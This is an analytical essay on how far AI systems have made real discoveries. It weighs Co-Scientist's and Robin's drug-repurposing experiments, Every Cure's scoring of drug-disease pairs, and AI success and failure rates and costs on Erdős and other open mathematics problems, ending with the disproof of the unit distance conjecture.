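Google and FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, have each used language models to look for new uses for existing drugs, which researchers call drug repurposing. This is narrower than Hanson's proposal and closer to Patel's original question. Google's system is called Co-Scientist, and FutureHouse's is called Robin. Drug repurposing suits this kind of search because drugs and diseases make a long but finite list of pairs, and doctors already know how safe most of the drugs are. Both groups also had a laboratory ready to test the suggestions, which the older literature-search programs usually lacked.

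### Leukaemia cells

Google announced Co-Scientist in 2025, and Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. The system runs several copies of the Gemini language model. Some propose hypotheses, some check them against the literature, and some compare them in pairs and rate them on the Elo scale used in chess. Others rewrite the leading hypotheses, and the cycle repeats. The pairwise comparisons serve as the filter in Gwern's scheme.

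Google's researchers limited the search to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which make 78,200 pairs. They then chose to focus on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates for that disease and picked five to test on leukaemia cells in dishes. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, stopped the cells from thriving.

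None of the three was a new idea. Gottweis and colleagues describe them as candidates with existing evidence, and doctors already prescribe binimetinib for melanoma and pacritinib for another cancer of the bone marrow. In a phase II trial, a mid-sized test in patients, binimetinib had shown limited efficacy against leukaemia that had resisted other treatment. Gottweis and colleagues reply that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, in patients who have not yet had any treatment. That use would be new, but an experiment on cell lines doesn't test it. Later in the paper, they credit the system with finding a use for binimetinib in frail patients who have already had many treatments, and who sound much like the patients in the phase II trial.

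A second experiment was closer to Patel's question. This time the researchers asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in a laboratory, and gave it no expert feedback. Experts chose three candidates from the top of the list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It blocks a protein, IRE1α, that other researchers had already explored as a target in this leukaemia, though not with this compound. Co-Scientist rated the idea as moderately novel. KIRA6 is a research chemical, not an approved drug, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

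In the headline result, KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against non-cancerous cells. It halved the growth of the leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar and that of the non-cancerous cells at 180. But the researchers also tested three other leukaemia lines. One needed 144 nanomolar, only a little less than the non-cancerous cells, and the other two needed 870 and 1,750. A dose high enough to hurt those two would do more damage to the non-cancerous cells.

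The system also proposed seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, but in another line, which resists chemotherapy, the drugs in some combinations weakened each other's effects.

Gottweis and colleagues compare Co-Scientist with human experts only through ratings. Seven biomedical researchers set 15 difficult problems and wrote down their own best guesses at the answers. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher Elo ratings than the experts' guesses, but the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament. The paper reports no experiment that tested the experts' guesses against the system's hypotheses.

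Another test used a question that a group of microbiologists had answered but not yet published on, which was how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist received the question and a little background, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis was the same as their explanation, that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses. This is good evidence that the system can correctly answer a question it is given, but the microbiologists had already recognized that the question was worth asking.

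### A scientist's picks against the system's

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, chose drug candidates himself and tested them in the same way as Co-Scientist's. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to cirrhosis. Peltz's team asked Co-Scientist how the disease might involve the epigenome, the chemical marks and packaging that help turn genes on and off. The scientists had therefore chosen both the disease and the general area in which to look for a treatment.

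Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. The team tested five drugs that do this on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. Four of the drugs, covering two of the three targets, prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. These were vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, and three BRD4 inhibitors. The fifth drug, a DNMT1 inhibitor, failed and was toxic.

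Peltz picked two other epigenetic targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, after reading the literature. EZH2 inhibitors had already reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment. Neither drug aimed at his targets worked in the organoids.

Two successes out of three against none out of two is a very small sample. If all five targets had been equally promising, both successes would still have fallen among Co-Scientist's three about 30 percent of the time. Peltz also chose his targets for their greater published support, according to the psychology news site PsyPost, and was not trying to be original. The result is therefore weak evidence that the system did better than choosing the targets with the most published support. It also depends on organoids that contain no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease, so a drug that fails in them might still work in a patient.

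Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) emphasizes that vorinostat blocked 91 percent of a damage response that can drive scarring. The figure comes from counting the genes whose packaging changed when the researchers triggered fibrosis. Guan and colleagues ran the same count for drugs they already knew to work in their organoids. One blocked all of the changes and another blocked 94 percent. The BRD4 inhibitor blocked only 43 percent but still prevented scarring, so the measure is a poor guide to how well a drug works.

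Neither successful target was new. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but in the next sentence they cite experiments in which it made scar-forming liver cells less active and reduced fibrosis in rodents. BRD4 was better known, since Ding and colleagues had proposed it as a target for liver fibrosis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2015, after JQ1, one of the same inhibitors, reduced scarring in mice. Gottweis and colleagues nevertheless present vorinostat as an example of an unexpected connection between cancer and liver fibrosis.

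Google answers that one of the drugs was hard to find. Peltz searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found more than 180,000 on liver fibrosis. PsyPost reports that seven of them mentioned vorinostat and only two had tested it against the disease. Picking those two out of 180,000 is still a rediscovery, though it is useful work and much like what Swanson did for Vosgerau's article on magnesium.

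### Robin and the ageing eye

Robin does more of the work than Co-Scientist because it also analyses the results of experiments and uses them to suggest the next ones. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. They chose the disease, and the system did the following:

1. It reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms of the disease and ranked ways of testing them. The top choice concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that engulfs worn-out pieces of the eye's light sensors. These cells do this less well in people with the disease.
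2. It reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 drugs that might make the cells engulf more.
3. A language model compared the 30 in pairs and ranked them.

The researchers tested the top five. They gave each to cells in a dish for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. A compound called Y-27632 worked by blocking ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

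*Put the Lab in the Loop*, a newsletter article about Robin, describes the humans' part as naming diseases and running the experiments, but they did somewhat more. Robin suggested feeding the cells real fragments of light sensors, but the researchers used beads because they had them available. They also wrote the instructions for analysing the data, and Ghareeb and colleagues admit that the analysis relies heavily on experts to word them well.

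The analysis is the weakest part of the result. Robin's software calculated that ripasudil multiplied engulfing by 7.5, while a human analysis put the figure at 1.75. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that decisions about which cells to count vary between people and between runs of the software. Both analyses showed that the drug helped, but the discovery is much less dramatic at the lower figure.

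*Nature* published the work in May 2026. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), an update from the same month, reports a check in primary human retinal cells, which are taken directly from human tissue, and a second hit called KL001.

Robin's reasoning fits Swanson's A-B-C model. ROCK inhibitors help retinal cells engulf debris, the cells do this poorly in dry macular degeneration, and so ROCK inhibitors might treat the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had proposed this before, although others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina.

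However, someone who read a single paper may have had most of what was needed to connect the two halves. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the idea to one paper in Robin's search, which showed that Y-27632 improved engulfing in sluggish retinal cells from human donors. They cite the same paper, with two others, as evidence that these cells get worse at engulfing with age and in macular degeneration. Going from Y-27632 to ripasudil was an even smaller step, because both drugs block the same enzyme.

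FutureHouse has disputed the complaint that the idea was obvious: its team thought it would have been very difficult to reach without the software, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, welcomed people on Twitter calling it obvious in retrospect, because that meant they believed it. The team also conceded that the result was not a "move-37" moment, referring to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) similarly calls the hypotheses from both systems "largely straightforward".

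But the puzzle asked for straightforward connections, so obviousness in hindsight doesn't count against Robin if the novelty claim is right. A better objection is that the drug and the disease were already close together in the literature on the eye, so Robin found a missing link within one specialty rather than across domains.

Ghareeb and colleagues give examples of how slowly people find new uses for drugs, though they didn't test any drugs picked by human experts. Scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on cells by 2010. Its ability to protect hearing follows from that action, but they took another ten years to discover it, and did so by screening large numbers of drugs in a laboratory. The paper gives lags of 22 years for ketamine, 13 for KarXT and five for leucovorin. These are selected cases, like the famous delays in the history of science, so they can't show how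 often such delays occur. They do show that thousands of qualified people have recently missed valuable connections in medicine.

### Every drug against every disease

Both systems started from a disease that someone had chosen. Every Cure, a non-profit, instead scores every pairing of a drug with a disease. Its co-founder David Fajgenbaum, like Swanson, had a personal reason to look for a treatment. He is a doctor who nearly died five times from a rare immune disease before finding that sirolimus, a drug for transplant patients, controlled it.

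Mentat's *Every Cure* reports that the organization's platform, MATRIX, scores about 75 million pairings of some 4,000 drugs with 18,000 diseases. MATRIX computes these scores from a network of medical facts, so it is more a successor to the older search programs than a test of what a language model can notice unaided. It is still the closest thing to an exhaustive search of the space that includes Patel's example.

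A high score falls far short of a discovery. Every Cure warns users that the scores show "biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". A drug may act on the right protein and still be too weak, too toxic, or no better than what patients already take.

The American government's health research agency, ARPA-H, funds the project. ARPA-H's *MATRIX* sets a target of at least 30 candidates, or one pair in every 2.5 million, to take into preclinical and clinical tests. In February 2026 the agency agreed to provide up to $76 million over three years for this stage, according to Global Genes' *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026). If the full amount covers exactly 30 candidates, each will cost about $2.5 million to evaluate. If three of them became treatments, that would be about $25 million per treatment.

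The project costs only about a dollar per pair scored because almost none of the pairs get tested. For the same reason, it can't measure the overall yield per pair. Even if all 30 candidates succeed, nobody will know how many good treatments remain among the other 75 million pairs. But the project could show what fraction of the top-ranked pairs are real treatments, which the field has never measured on this scale.

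### From a dish to a patient

The table gives the results of the laboratory tests. For liver fibrosis it counts targets instead of drugs.

| Who proposed the candidates | Disease | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, earlier evidence allowed | Leukaemia | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, no earlier evidence | Leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
| Co-Scientist | Liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |
| Peltz | Liver fibrosis | 2 | 0 |
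| Robin, first round | Dry macular degeneration | 5 | At least 1 |
| Robin, second round | Dry macular degeneration | 10 | At least 1 |

Six of Co-Scientist's 11 candidates worked, as did at least two of Robin's 15. These rates are high, but they cover only top-ranked candidates, in some cases after experts had picked the most promising ones. Lower-ranked candidates would probably do worse.

Most of the experiments also lack a comparison for their success rates. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, so oncologists working by themselves, or even a random draw of cancer drugs, might have done at least as well as three successes out of five. Only the liver experiment tested a person's choices alongside the system's. The count of successes falls further if they must also be new. Of the 26 candidates the two systems proposed for testing, KIRA6 and ripasudil, and perhaps KL001, have the best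 claims to be new pairings of a drug with a disease, and researchers had already studied the targets of KIRA6 and ripasudil in closely related work.

Success in a dish is also weak evidence that a drug will help patients. Binimetinib stopped leukaemia cells at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, one of the most impressive results in Google's paper, but it had already disappointed in a trial. Cerivastatin worked in a dish too, but its maker withdrew it in 2001 after patients died from muscle breakdown. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver fibrosis have looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients. Ripasudil's problem is more practical, because patients take it for glaucoma as eye drops that act at the front of the eye, while macular degeneration damages the retina at the back.

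Articles on repurposing often state that about 30 percent of repurposed drugs win approval, compared with about 10 percent of new drugs. These figures rest on little evidence, and they cover drugs that a company has already decided to develop. They therefore overstate the chances of a compound that has only passed a test on cells.

The published experiments with Co-Scientist and Robin used only cells and organoids, and Nature Asia's summary of both papers notes that treatments based on Robin's findings would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Every Cure has got slightly further. Mentat describes one man who recovered from a deadly flare of immune disease on a drug that the organization's model had picked, but a single recovery, with no comparison group, can't show that the drug caused it. Swanson's fish oil idea was supported by a placebo-controlled trial three years after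 he published it. The models' proposals are less than three years old, and although they include several plausible drugs, none has yet become an established treatment.

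## Lists of open mathematics problems: counts for models and mathematicians

Discoveries are easier to score in mathematics than in medicine. Mathematicians keep public lists of unsolved problems that both people and models can try, and a proof is either right or wrong. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language called Lean. Several groups have now counted models' failures on these lists as well as their solutions, but the counts for mathematicians are much less complete.

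### The Erdős problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, scattered his questions over more than a thousand papers and often offered prizes for the answers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started a website to collect them. By August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine.

Some of the problems have occupied specialists for decades, while others attracted hardly any attention until Bloom put them online. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. For this reason, Bloom has criticized people who use his whole list as a benchmark for AI.

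The neglected problems, though, are the most relevant to the missing-discoveries puzzle. If a known technique would solve an open problem and nobody has tried it, the solution is much like an easy connection, since finding it only takes someone who knows both the technique and the problem. But the two may well belong to the same field, and the solver doesn't have to notice the question, because Erdős already asked it.

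### Monthly counts before and after

Between January 2024 and August 2025, before people used AI heavily on the list, 111 problems went from open to solved, or about 5.6 a month. Some had old solutions that somebody had only just found or checked.

The pace then rose to roughly 23 problems a month. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026) reported on 12 February that AI had helped move about 100 problems to solved since October. In most cases the AI had found an existing answer in the literature. A month later Tao gave Patel a lower figure, about fifty, probably because he was stricter about what counts as solving a problem.

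*Erdős problems in the AI era*, a web page that tracks changes to the site's database, covers a longer period. From October 2025 to September 2026, it lists 171 changes from open to solved and six changes back. That is about 14 solutions a month, two and a half times the earlier rate. Only 88 of the changes came before the end of February, counting problems solved with or without AI, so Scientific American's hundred presumably includes some problems that already had solutions when Bloom added them.

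More people working on the list would have raised the count even if the models had contributed nothing, so these figures can't be read as human speed before and AI speed after. In August 2025 Bloom let visitors comment on the problems, and a community of amateurs and professionals formed around the site. Some of them worked without AI. Wouter van Doorn, for example, who has a day job in customer service, made progress on one problem by himself that November and discussed it with Tao in the comments.

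The dates are unreliable too, because they show when someone updated the database rather than when someone found the proof. The tracker has no changes for the first 17 days of October 2026, although OpenAI posted solutions to several Erdős problems on the 6th.

The count also depends on which problems are left. The tracker shows 96 changes in the first half of its year and 75 in the second, while the models were getting much better. People may have solved the easiest problems first. Some of the best human solvers had also lost interest. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he stopped trying once AI began to solve them.

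Rediscoveries complicate the counts in both periods. On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and Liam Price had used a model to solve Erdős problem 333. As far as they knew, this was the first time a model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question in 1977. Barreto and Price then used GPT-5.2 Pro on problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

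Barreto and Price also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to treat the problem as easier than it was. A low success rate may partly reflect how people ask. This gives some belated support to Tabarrok's quip that nobody had asked the models for discoveries, since a person could ask and still get a worse answer than the model could give.

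### Why announced successes are hard to interpret

In his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that most of the evidence about AI and open problems did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom summarize four of his objections:

- Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.
- They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
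- Skilled mathematicians may have steered the model towards the answer.
- Part of the solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the model's training text.

OpenAI's results from August 2026 show why the first two matter. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten successes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices it charged for an existing model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read this as just under $2,000 per problem, but if the total covers all ten, the average is about $200. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it paid to attempt without solving. At $200 per attempt, nine failures for every success would raise the cost to $2,000 per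 solution, and 99 failures would raise it to $20,000. At $2,000 per attempt, both figures would be ten times as high.

Even a complete count of solutions can mislead if it treats all problems as equal. Bloom roughly estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of the highest calibre, including the unit distance conjecture. The other solutions increase the count much more than they advance mathematics.

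### Sweeps that count the failures

In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The model solved four, or about 0.6 percent, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Like Vosgerau's article on magnesium, those nine solutions had gone unnoticed by the people interested in the question.

The model settled 1.9 percent of the problems, counting both kinds, which fits Tao's estimate that a given tool succeeds on 1 or 2 percent. Volunteers have also started to publish failed attempts. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public collection of models' attempts at Erdős problems, has separate grades for partial progress, promising but unverified arguments, correct solutions and answers that were already known.

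A second Google DeepMind team reported in May that its system AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem it tried, all 353 attempts cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per problem resolved.

The nine successes look less impressive up close. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements written in Lean, and that several statements can belong to one problem. The nine covered seven problems:

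- The system clearly resolved four of them.
- For a fifth, the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density".
- The other two are still open, because the system settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

The 353 problems were the ones volunteers had chosen to translate into Lean, so they are neither a random sample of the list nor its most important problems.

### Sixty-eight hard problems

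Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. He picked 68 conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human settled it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models did on them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to write a proof or disproof in Lean without human help.

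OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247.

Two successes against none could easily be luck. The better evidence that Astra was ahead comes from further attempts that Epoch AI made with larger budgets and different settings. Astra succeeded every time it tried the same two problems, in six attempts at one and four at the other. It also resolved three more, although not reliably:

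| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and failed every time. On the five problems in the table, 70 percent of its attempts succeeded. An average success rate obscures this difference, so someone who used it to decide how often to retry a problem would waste a lot of money. Solving all five cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each, so the other three solutions cost far more than the first two.

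Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and was probably the oldest of his problems still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best earlier construction, the largest number was about 22 percent of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2^n.

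Astra's proof uses linear algebra, and Bloom found it more natural to rewrite the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. The disproof of problem 74, a question about colouring infinite networks, is elementary, and a mathematician could in principle have found it decades ago. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak to existing methods that everyone missed, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. If some of these solutions turn out to be small tweaks, even the problems that specialists had studied most included some with easy solutions.

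The models had no internet access, but they could consult 476,000 mathematics papers. In a separate test on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, access to these papers did not change the success rate. This is some evidence against the assumption behind Patel's puzzle, that knowing more should by itself lead to discoveries. However, the models may already have remembered most of what they needed from the papers.

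The 3 percent probably understates mathematical ability, because everything had to be written in Lean. If a proof relies on standard results that nobody has yet put into Lean, the model has to prove those as well. OpenAI's argument about unit distances filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The score also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by humans or machines. OpenAI had solved many of them at once earlier that month.

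### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems from across mathematics. This time OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which left little opportunity for a mathematician to steer the model through the proof.

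The headline rate is 372 of the 4,000 problems the model tried, or 9.3 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks this figure down. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9 percent of those tried. In another 27 percent, the model solved special cases. About 156 problems came with a complete proof in Lean, so the rate is 3.9 percent if only fully computer-checked results count.

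OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A wrong sign invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Together, the 17 are about 2 percent of the manuscripts, but readers had had only four days to look for errors.

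Leech and colleagues report that the release covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. That is 18 percent, about twice the rate for the whole set. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved before were neglected, but that apparently isn't true of most problems in this release. A ranking made by AI models is a rough guide to importance, and it may favour the kinds of problem that models can solve. Still, the model clearly didn't get its results only from neglected problems.

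The cost per solution is uncertain. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. Both figures leave out the failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems cost as much, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or between about $1,700 and $17,000 for each of the 234 full solutions. The cost could be higher if the model spent longer on the problems it couldn't solve. At least one result, a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, also needed a different procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took much more than three hours.

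The table compares the sweeps, counting only new solutions.

| Date in 2026 | System | Tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini | 700 problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| August | GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| August | Four other models | 68 hard conjectures each | 0 | 0% |
| October | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 4,000 problems | About 234 | 5.9% |

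The rates mostly rise, but the rows differ in the problems, the budget and the kind of proof required, so we can't tell from the table how fast the models improved. Failure was by far the most common outcome in every sweep, though anyone who saw only the announcements would have guessed otherwise.

### What would mathematicians score?

Mathematicians always score zero on a list of open problems, because any problem they solve is taken off the list. Astra's score of 3 percent therefore doesn't mean that it beat mathematicians by three percentage points.

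The First Proof project has the opposite bias. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had already solved but not published. In the project's second round, four AI systems tried the problems, and expert referees passed at least one answer to seven of the ten. The human score was ten out of ten only because the contributors left out the questions they had failed to answer.

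Bloom's full list, including solved problems, is a better basis for comparison. When the tracker began in September 2025, 352 of its 992 problems (35 percent) had solutions, nearly all by humans. That rate is far higher than in any of the sweeps, but it includes the easy problems that people solved early, and mathematicians as a whole had up to 94 years and as many attempts as they liked. The models made one or a few attempts at each remaining problem.

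There is hardly any data on individual mathematicians. If Alon's few dozen solutions mean 36 over a 40-year career, he solved about one Erdős problem a year while doing a great deal of other mathematics, and few people alive have done better. To calculate his success rate, we would need to know how many Erdős problems he tried and gave up on. Nobody records the problems mathematicians drop or the hours they spend on them.

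One of the few figures for hours comes from Jake Boggan, a disappointed amateur whose comment Willison (2026) reposted. Boggan said he had spent "thousands of hours" on a problem that appeared in OpenAI's October release. Those hours should count toward the total human effort, but a list of published papers would not include them. The closest figure to a proper count is InnoCentive's, at about 1,200 hours per solved problem, but it also leaves out the people who gave up.

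Because the real figures are missing, the comparison below uses an invented mathematician. She tries ten of Bloom's 68 problems, spends 500 hours on each at $60 an hour, and solves one. The figures for Astra come from Epoch AI's main run, except for the hours, which are an estimate. The two successful attempts cost about $15 an hour, so a $300 attempt should last about 20 hours, and 68 attempts about 1,350 hours.

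| | GPT-6 Astra | Invented mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 68 | 10 |
| Problems solved | 2 | 1 |
| Solved per problem tried | 3% | 10% |
| Hours per solution | About 680 | 5,000 |
| Cost per solution | About $10,000 | $300,000 |

The mathematician's success rate per problem is more than three times Astra's, but Astra takes about a seventh of the hours and a thirtieth of the money. She is the better choice for someone who wants a particular problem solved, and Astra is the better choice for someone who wants as many problems on the list solved as possible, no matter which.

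These verdicts depend on the invented numbers, and a success rate of one in ten is probably generous for problems that have resisted specialists for decades. At a lower rate, she would lose her lead per problem and fall even further behind on the other two measures. The verdict on cost is the most secure. At $60 an hour, a mathematician could match Astra's $10,000 only by solving one of these problems for every 167 hours of work, or about one a month, including time spent on failed attempts.

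The table's cost for Astra leaves out training the model and the work of Bloom and others who selected the problems, checked the Lean statements and are still trying to understand the proofs. Its cost for the mathematician leaves out her education. Neither omission seems likely to close a thirtyfold gap for a model that many people share, but they could narrow it considerably.

It is also unfair to judge mathematicians by someone else's list. Researchers normally choose questions that suit their methods and drop the ones that go nowhere, so they get more results per hour than they would on ten problems Bloom picked for their difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma, or intermediate result, is often much harder than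 proving it. A mathematician's hours include finding what to prove, which in the sweeps Erdős and others had done before the models started.

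## Famous problems that experts had failed to solve

For most of the problems on Bloom's list, nobody knows how many people tried and gave up, but specialists are known to have worked on the unit distance problem for 80 years. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it in May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, simplifies the proof and discusses why people had missed it. The disproof is the clearest cross-domain connection a model has made, because it uses the theory of number fields to answer a question about points on a flat surface.

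### Points one unit apart

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better in 1946 by using a longer distance within the grid. A point in a grid has eight neighbours at a distance of √5, because 5 = 1² + 2². It has 32 neighbours at a distance of √1,105, because 1,105 is the sum of two squares in four different ways. Shrinking the grid until that distance equals one unit gives almost 16n pairs. The number is half of 32n because each pair contains two points, and it falls slightly short of 16n because points near the edge have fewer neighbours.

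As n grows, Erdős's method finds distances at which points have more neighbours, but the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. According to OpenAI (2026), the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best proven upper limit on the number of pairs is still about n^(4/3), from 1984.

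The factor n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10^21, so the disproof won't improve any arrangement that a person could draw. It matters because it shows that the grid is not the best possible pattern.

### How number fields supply more pairs

The argument starts from Erdős's grid and changes the kind of number that labels its points:

1. Each grid point corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two factors among these numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 and 17 split in the same way.
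2. Multiplying one factor of each prime gives a number at a fixed distance from zero. Three primes offer 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 choices, and quarter turns make that 32, the number of neighbours at √1,105.
3. Erdős got more neighbours by using more primes. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow too, and the extra points cancel most of the gain.
4. The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. It used number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with solutions to polynomial equations. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for the field containing the Gaussian integers. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime splits into f pairs of factors, so it alone offers 2^f choices.
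5. Each number in such a field gives a point with f coordinates, every one of them a point in the plane. The construction takes the points inside a bounded region and keeps only their first coordinate. The model chose fields in which a step of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so most steps stay inside the region.

Raising the degree usually spreads the numbers more thinly and leaves fewer of the 2^f choices corresponding to actual numbers. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that there are infinite towers of fields in which these effects remain limited.

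An invented example shows why that is enough. Suppose a field of degree 2f gives n = 1,000^f points, each with 2^f neighbours. At f = 10 there are 10^30 points with 1,024 neighbours each, and at f = 20 there are 10^60 points with about a million each. In both cases the number of neighbours is about n^0.1. The true exponent is much smaller, but it is still a fixed power of n, which Erdős thought impossible.

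The proof needed no new theory. It relies on the 1964 theorem and on an idea that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007. Others had already used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, but nobody had applied them to this problem. The fields are also a little closer than they look, because Erdős's own grid was an application of number theory.

OpenAI found the proof while running a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced it in one attempt, and people then used another AI tool to improve the writing. The model's proof used many primes, which made it more complicated than necessary. Sawin noticed after reading it that one prime was enough.

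### Four conditions at once

Noga Alon, who heard Erdős talk about the problem many times, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, along with many from other fields. Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. In April 2026, a month before the model solved it, Bloom put the problem on a list of Erdős's ten best, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial and neglected.

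Bloom thinks a person would have had to meet four conditions to find the disproof:

- spend a significant amount of time on the problem;
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept saying it was true;
- believe that extending the grid to other number fields was worth a lot of work;
- know the theory of number fields well enough to see that existing results would complete the argument.

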